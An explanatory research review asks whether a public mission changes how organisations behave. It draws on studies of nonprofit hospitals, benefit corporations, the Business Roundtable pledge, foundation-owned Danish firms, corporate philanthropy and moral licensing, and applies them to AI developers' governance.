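Five AI developers are too few to separate the effect of a mission from the effects of founders, competitors and lawsuits, but studies of other industries have compared hundreds or thousands of organisations. Most of their results suggest that a stated purpose does little by itself to change how an organisation behaves, and one field experiment suggests that a firm's good works can make its workers behave worse. Danish companies owned by foundations are the most encouraging case, but the research on them covers ownership, debt and employment, with little on critics or regulators.

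### Which designs can identify a cause

In other industries too, conscientious founders may both adopt a public mission and obey the law, so the mission can look more effective than it is. Researchers can compare each company with others of the same size and industry, but this doesn't account for differences in the founders' characters, which no database records.

An experiment avoids this problem by leaving the choice to chance. If a coin toss decides which workers hear about their employer's charitable giving, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a large difference in their conduct probably comes from what they heard. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a new law partly replaces the coin toss, because it changes the incentives of many organisations that didn't choose it.

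| Subject | Comparison | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals around a change in funding | How the money affected each type, though not the effect of being a nonprofit |
| Benefit corporations | Companies' published reports against their legal duty to report | How many complied, with no comparison group |
| A pledge by chief executives | Signatories and similar companies, before and after | A correlation |
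| Foundation-owned companies | Danish companies with different kinds of owner | A correlation |
| Corporate giving | Nonprofits' comments to regulators, with and without a recent grant | A correlation, with timing that makes a causal link more plausible |
| A firm's good works | Temporary workers assigned at random | A cause, for those workers and that task |

### Nonprofit hospitals

Hospitals suit the question well because nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals do much the same work, often in the same town. In the early 1990s California began paying extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients, and *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) used the change as a natural experiment.

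A hospital qualified for the new money once low-income patients made up more than about a quarter of its work. This made patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, more profitable, while uninsured patients mostly remained a cost. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals alike drew profitable Medicaid patients, but not uninsured ones, away from government hospitals, and added much of the money to their financial reserves. A nonprofit devoted to the poor had reason to treat both groups and to spend the money on their care.

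Duggan concluded that the people running private nonprofits were "just as responsive to financial incentives" as those running for-profit hospitals, and no more altruistic. Government hospitals reacted differently because the local governments that owned them cut their funding as the new money came in. California's hospitals received several billion dollars in the scheme's first five years, but Duggan found no improvement in the health of poor patients.

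California wanted hospitals to take more Medicaid patients, so a nonprofit that did so wasn't necessarily acting against its purpose. The treatment of the uninsured is better evidence, because there the nonprofits' purpose conflicted with their financial interest, and they chose the financial interest.

In a 2002 follow-up, Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals reacted more strongly to the payments when more nearby hospitals were for-profit. If competition affects AI developers the same way, OpenAI's mission should restrain it less than the same mission would restrain a research laboratory with no rivals, because OpenAI competes with its main rivals for customers, staff and chips.

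Some other research is more favorable to nonprofits. Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo studied 359 hospital closures between 1987 and 2000 and found that the cost of unpaid care rose sharply at nearby hospitals, according to ScienceBlog. Nonprofits bore most of that cost. However, federal law requires hospitals to treat anyone who needs emergency care, so the result may depend more on where nonprofits are than on how generous they choose to be.

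Duggan has since studied government hospitals that became private. Their admissions fell by 8.5% and their full-time staff by about 8%, according to SIEPR's *When public hospitals go private, low-income patients lose*. These figures combine nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, so they don't show whether the nonprofits cut less. Center for American Progress' *Policies to hold nonprofit hospitals accountable* describes little difference in quality of care attributable to ownership.

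Duggan's main result probably carries over to OpenAI fairly well. A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders, so on Hansmann's theory it should face less pressure for profit than a company with outside investors. If hospitals without investors still respond to financial incentives, it would be surprising if a mission alone stopped the OpenAI PBC from doing so. But Duggan measured routine decisions about which patients to admit, whereas subpoenaing a critic is rare and its financial benefit is much harder to calculate.

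### Benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), Delaware's version of the benefit corporation. Most states that recognise benefit corporations require each one to publish a regular report on the good it has done. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Murray (2015) checked how many did so.

In July 2014 Murray checked all 123 benefit corporations formed in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia by the end of 2012. Of these, 23 had closed, merged or become inactive. He searched the websites of the other 100 and tried to contact the 24 that had no website. Only eight of the 100 had a report. Leaving out the 22 companies that never answered would raise the rate to about 10%, still far below the 30% to 60% he had expected.

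Many of these companies were young and had little money, and one manager seemed not to know that a business without revenue still had to report. Murray also blames weak enforcement. Most of the states' laws set no specific penalty for a missing report, and customers can't sue over one.

In *Benefit Corporations*, a later study with a much larger sample, Wilburn and Wilburn (2019) looked for reports from 1,530 companies and found that most had published none. The companies with excellent reports had either cared about social responsibility before they became benefit corporations or held a separate private certification. This suggests that the legal form attracted some conscientious companies but did little to make others conscientious.

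Delaware requires less reporting than most states. The Delaware Code's *Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023) requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years, but doesn't require the company to publish it. The California agreement requires OpenAI to publish a report every year, which is a stronger duty to the public than an ordinary Delaware PBC has. OpenAI is also far more visible than the companies in Murray's sample, and an attorney general can enforce the agreement. Murray's 8% is therefore a poor forecast of whether OpenAI will publish a report, though it is better evidence of how companies treat a duty that nobody checks.

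Large listed companies can't use a lack of lawyers or money as an excuse. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) read the charters of the 19 PBCs, excluding shell companies, that had traded on a stock exchange by the end of 2023, and compared 17 of them with 340 ordinary companies of similar size and time on the market.

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can become an ordinary company by amending its charter. Only four of the 19 PBCs studied required a supermajority vote for that change, although 13 of the other 15 required one to change other parts of their charters. None made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public purpose. The PBCs closely resembled ordinary companies in board composition and social responsibility ratings.

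Nine of the 19 had shares with unequal votes, which usually keep the founders in control. Dammann notes that such shares protect the mission only while those founders support it. The same is true of the special share that Anthropic's founders hold. Dammann doesn't conclude that the PBC form is a sham. Sixteen of the companies had at least one meaningful sign of commitment, if private certification counts, and companies whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs tended to write stronger charters, so he thinks it is too early to tighten the law.

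OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than most of the companies Dammann studied, since each lets a body other than its ordinary shareholders choose most or all of its directors. But Dammann measured what companies had promised in their charters, so his results can't show whether a stronger charter leads a company to treat critics or officials better.

Researchers also lack a full list of benefit corporations to sample from. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) confirmed nearly 7,000 from public records in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 of them were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing. The Center found no public list for Delaware, where OpenAI's business and Anthropic are incorporated. Studies may therefore overrepresent companies that advertise their status relative to those that have forgotten about it.

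The Grunin Center also compared how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the Pentagon in February 2026. Because two public benefit corporations gave opposite answers to similar demands, it concluded that the legal form "did not function as a governance constraint". That seems right, since the form lets each board weigh its purpose as it sees fit, but Anthropic's mission may still have affected its response. Customers exerted more visible pressure than company law did. In the days after OpenAI announced its deal, people removed ChatGPT from their iPhones at nearly four times the usual rate.

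### The Business Roundtable pledge

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies, declared in a statement with 181 signatures that companies should deliver value to workers, communities and others as well as to shareholders. The statement had no legal force, so it offers a test of whether companies that profess a wider purpose behave better.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) studied the 141 signatories that were publicly traded in the United States and had enough data. It weighted the non-signatories to match the signatories, on average, in size and industry. It measured misconduct using a database of federal penalties above $5,000 for matters such as workplace safety, underpayment and pollution.

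The signatories had more environmental and labour violations than their peers and paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no lower and sometimes higher. They spent more on lobbying, received more government subsidies, and more often advised shareholders to vote against other shareholders' proposals. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no improvement relative to peers after the companies signed, though they could follow the companies for only a short time.

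The lobbying result is the most relevant to how companies treat regulators. Professing a broad purpose was correlated with spending more on lobbying, but spending totals don't show what companies lobbied for. Some signatories may have wanted stricter rules.

The pledge can't have caused violations that came before it. Companies with poor records may have signed to improve their image, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that some wanted to distract regulators, although they concede that they can't test this directly. Another possibility is that well-known companies attract more inspections than obscure ones of the same size. The 59 companies that signed later had records no worse than those of non-signatories, but that group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

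Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the signatories who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said their board of directors had not approved it. Chief executives normally consult the board before a major change of strategy, so most of them probably didn't consider signing to be one. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the executives had signed "mostly for show", as quoted by Dammann. The executives may instead have thought the statement described what their companies already did, but the record of violations makes that less plausible.

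Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found more favourable evidence. Signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to stop doing business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also scored better on treatment of the environment, employees and communities. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found better scores too, but argue that such scores mostly reflect how much companies disclose, whatever the disclosures contain.

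Leaving Russia is a more demanding test because it could cost a company money. The result is consistent with the record of violations, since a company may respond to a widely publicized moral question and still underpay its staff. Public attention may be relevant, because customers and journalists were watching what companies did about Russia and few people follow federal penalties of $5,000.

The pledge is a poor comparison for OpenAI's mission, because the mission creates legal duties and determines who appoints the directors. The pledge is more like the principles OpenAI published for its policy work and the voluntary frameworks that developers sign, which executives can adopt without changing anyone's legal duties. The evidence from the Roundtable gives outsiders little reason to rely on such principles and frameworks.

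### Companies owned by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a business, usually because a founder gave it the shares. Such foundations control Carlsberg, Bosch and Novo Nordisk and are the closest parallel to the OpenAI Foundation.

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies owned by foundations with companies that had other kinds of owner. It found that foundations kept their companies for longer, and that these companies replaced managers less often, relied less on debt, and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. The review chapter *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reports that foundation-owned companies also tend to pay their employees well and dismiss them less often.

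Economists had expected foundation-owned companies to perform badly, because a foundation's directors often choose their own successors and answer to no owner. Studies have mostly found that these companies do as well financially as others, or slightly better. This is the most favourable evidence for OpenAI's structure, since a nonprofit owner can evidently run a successful business without pushing for short-term profits.

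It is less clear whether foundation ownership causes the good behaviour. A founder who gives a company away has probably built an unusual one, and a company that already treats its staff well may continue to do so under any owner. Ownership is also stable partly by definition, since Thomsen and colleagues explain that the foundations' charters oblige them to keep the company going and own it for the long run.

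OpenAI's mission differs on this point, because the OpenAI Charter commits the company, in some circumstances, to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. A Danish foundation that fought off a threat to its company would be doing what its charter requires, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would first have to consider whether the threat also endangered humanity.

OpenAI also keeps needing more money from investors, whereas companies with little debt and steady profits can have an owner who is willing to wait for returns. Rarely replacing managers may help a brewery that plans decades ahead, but it may also mean that nobody supervises them. Low executive turnover at OpenAI would be weak evidence of good governance, because its board tried to replace the chief executive and failed.

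Nine industrial foundations helped fund the Danish research, including those that control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. The 2018 article omitted this, and Thomsen and colleagues (2019) added it in a correction. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' freedom, and the funding doesn't make the data wrong, but the funders had an interest in the answer. The findings would be more convincing if researchers without such funding replicated them.

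Thomsen, who supports foundation ownership, writes in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that it needs exceptional leadership and robust governance. If it works only with unusually good directors, people can't draw reassurance about OpenAI from the Danish results until they know how its directors behave.

### Corporate giving and comments to regulators

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before finalising it. Officials may give extra weight to a nonprofit that agrees with a company, because they assume the nonprofit has no stake in the outcome. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption with data on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. They used tax forms to trace grants from large companies' charitable foundations to nonprofits, then looked at which organisations commented on which rules.

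A nonprofit that had received at least $5,000 from a company's foundation was 76% more likely to comment within a year on a rule that the company had also commented on, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. The increase is relative, so a nonprofit that would otherwise have had a 1% chance of commenting on a rule would have a 1.76% chance after a grant. The change is small for one nonprofit, but a company that gives to several hundred could gain a few apparently independent allies.

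The nonprofits' comments also tended to use language similar to the donor's. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) reported in an earlier version of the paper that when a company's recent grantees commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written.

Companies often support nonprofits that share their interests, so some of this correlation would exist even if no company wanted anything in return. Bertrand and colleagues adjusted for shared interests, and the short time between grant and comment makes a coincidence less likely. They can't fully rule out that companies give to groups they expect to speak up anyway. In that case the money would strengthen existing opinions without changing them, but officials would still overestimate how independent the groups were.

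In the 2010s, campaigns for taxes and other restrictions on sugary drinks failed after nonprofits funded by Coca-Cola and PepsiCo spoke against the measures, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), a companion study by Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, offers stronger evidence of causation. It found that when members of Congress joined committees that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in their districts. Companies don't assign committee seats, so a change in the district's needs is unlikely to explain the increase. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, equal to 35% of spending on federal lobbying.

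If the same share of the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation plans to give in a year had a political motive, that would be $63 million, about 21 times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in 2025. This figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate. A corporate foundation normally serves the company that created it, whereas the OpenAI Foundation legally controls OpenAI. That difference is less reassuring because the two boards share most of their directors.

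The OpenAI Foundation has also announced many of its grants publicly, which makes them easier for officials to discover than most of the grants in the study. But nonprofits mainly fear that grantees will keep quiet about OpenAI, and Bertrand and colleagues could only count the comments that nonprofits made. Their results link corporate grants to nonprofits' public positions but don't show whether grants also silence critics.

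### Good works and cheating workers

John List and Fatemeh Momeni came closer to the ideal comparison in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021) by assigning a firm's support for charity at random. They hired people online to transcribe text and told some of them that the firm supported a charity. The workers, who thought it was an ordinary job, got 10% of their pay in advance, so they could take money without doing the work properly (Quartz, *Employees at socially conscious companies are more likely to lie*).

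*When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports that some workers cheated in every group, but 24% more did so when the firm did good works. For example, if 25 in 100 workers would have cheated anyway, 31 would cheat at a firm that did good works. The published version covers more than 1,500 workers, while an earlier working paper reported a 20% increase among more than 3,000. The conclusion stayed the same, but such a large change in the sample is a reason to want an independent replication.

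List and Momeni also varied how much the firm gave. Chicago Booth reports that cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage to charity, and by 53% when they moved 29%. But the larger donation came with a larger pay cut, so some workers may have cheated because they felt underpaid.

This is the best evidence of the six that good works can cause bad conduct, but the conduct is very different from what concerns OpenAI's critics. The workers cheated their employer for their own benefit, but a lawyer who sends an excessive subpoena is usually trying to help the employer. The workers also had one short job, no future at the firm, and no part in choosing the charity, whereas many of OpenAI's staff have spent years on work they believe serves its mission.

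### Moral licensing and publication bias

List and Momeni attribute the cheating to moral licensing. The view that a mission makes developers treat critics and regulators more harshly relies partly on this effect, so the strength of the evidence for the effect matters.

In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015), Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who has just done something good behaves worse than about 62% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if licensing didn't exist. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch found almost the same average in *Moral licensing* (2017), with stronger effects in Western samples.

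The studies were too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. They had 81 participants on average, which would give a typical study less than a 30% chance of detecting it. A study with two equal groups needs about 330 participants for an 80% chance. Researchers who find nothing in a small study often can't publish it or don't try, which leaves too many positive results in the journals. Blanken and colleagues found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

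*Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) applied two statistical corrections to the estimated moral licensing effect. One reduced it to 0.18, and the other to slightly below zero. The results differ because the corrections are based on different assumptions about which results are missing. Several large replications had also found a much smaller effect or none.

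More recent work suggests that the average effect hides an important difference between people who are observed and people who are not. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.65 when other people observed the participants and only 0.13 when nobody did. After a correction for publication bias, there was still moderate evidence of licensing in front of observers. Licensing may therefore depend more on having earned credit with an audience than on reassuring oneself that one is good.

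If so, licensing could matter for AI developers, which profess their missions very publicly. But an audience first has to give a developer credit for its mission. OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity may have earned it some credit with customers and legislators, but very little with nonprofits that already thought it was breaking that promise.

Ferguson and colleagues (2024) found that good behaviour reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured harmful behaviour afterwards, where the effect was 0.25. In studies where people agreed to a small helpful request, they became more willing to agree to another. Burdening a critic with legal costs would count as harmful behaviour, so the licensing result does not rule out the hardening view.

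A mission's effect may also depend on how much the developer has sacrificed for it. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists evidence that people tend to allow themselves to behave worse after a good deed that required no sacrifice, and to keep behaving well after one that did. On this evidence, a developer that has already made a sacrifice for its mission, such as giving up a contract, might be more likely to make another, while one that has only written a mission statement might behave worse. Donnelly warns that researchers don't yet understand well when each response occurs. The evidence also comes from individuals, and companies may behave differently.

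### Where the field studies and the experiments disagree

In List and Momeni's experiment, good works made conduct worse. The Roundtable study suggests a different order, because the signatories already had worse records before they made their pledge. If moral licensing had a strong effect in large companies, the signatories' conduct should also have deteriorated after 2019, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal report only that it did not improve. The pledge seems more likely to have attracted companies with something to hide than to have made their conduct worse.

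The Danish studies conflict with the experiment more directly, since companies with nonprofit owners appear to treat their workers better. One explanation is that unusually good companies end up with such owners. Another is that the benefits of nonprofit ownership take decades to appear, so an experiment that lasts for one transcription job can't detect them.

A mission may restrain a company mainly through the people it attracts. The experiment deliberately excluded this effect by assigning online workers at random, so they hadn't chosen their employer for its charity. It could therefore find that an employer's charity makes people behave worse even if, in real companies, the better staff it attracts more than make up for this. Field studies include the effect of recruitment but can't easily separate it from other differences between companies.

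Companies also have lawyers, boards and procedures that can restrain or amplify what individuals are inclined to do. Duggan's study of hospitals and Bertrand and colleagues' study of corporate foundations therefore deserve more weight in predicting how an AI developer will behave than the laboratory evidence on moral licensing. Both studies concern organisations that professed or funded good causes while responding to money or government. They suggest that financial interest explains much of what such organisations do, without assuming that a mission made anyone behave worse.

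None of this research compares how companies with and without a nonprofit owner treat their critics and regulators. Researchers could study this without waiting for more AI developers, because several foundation-owned companies, including Novo Nordisk and Bosch, compete with ordinary ones under the same regulators. The European Union publishes a register of lobbyists and many of the comments companies submit on proposed laws, so researchers could check whether foundation-owned companies oppose costly safety rules less often than their competitors do. They could also check whether these companies sue their critics less.
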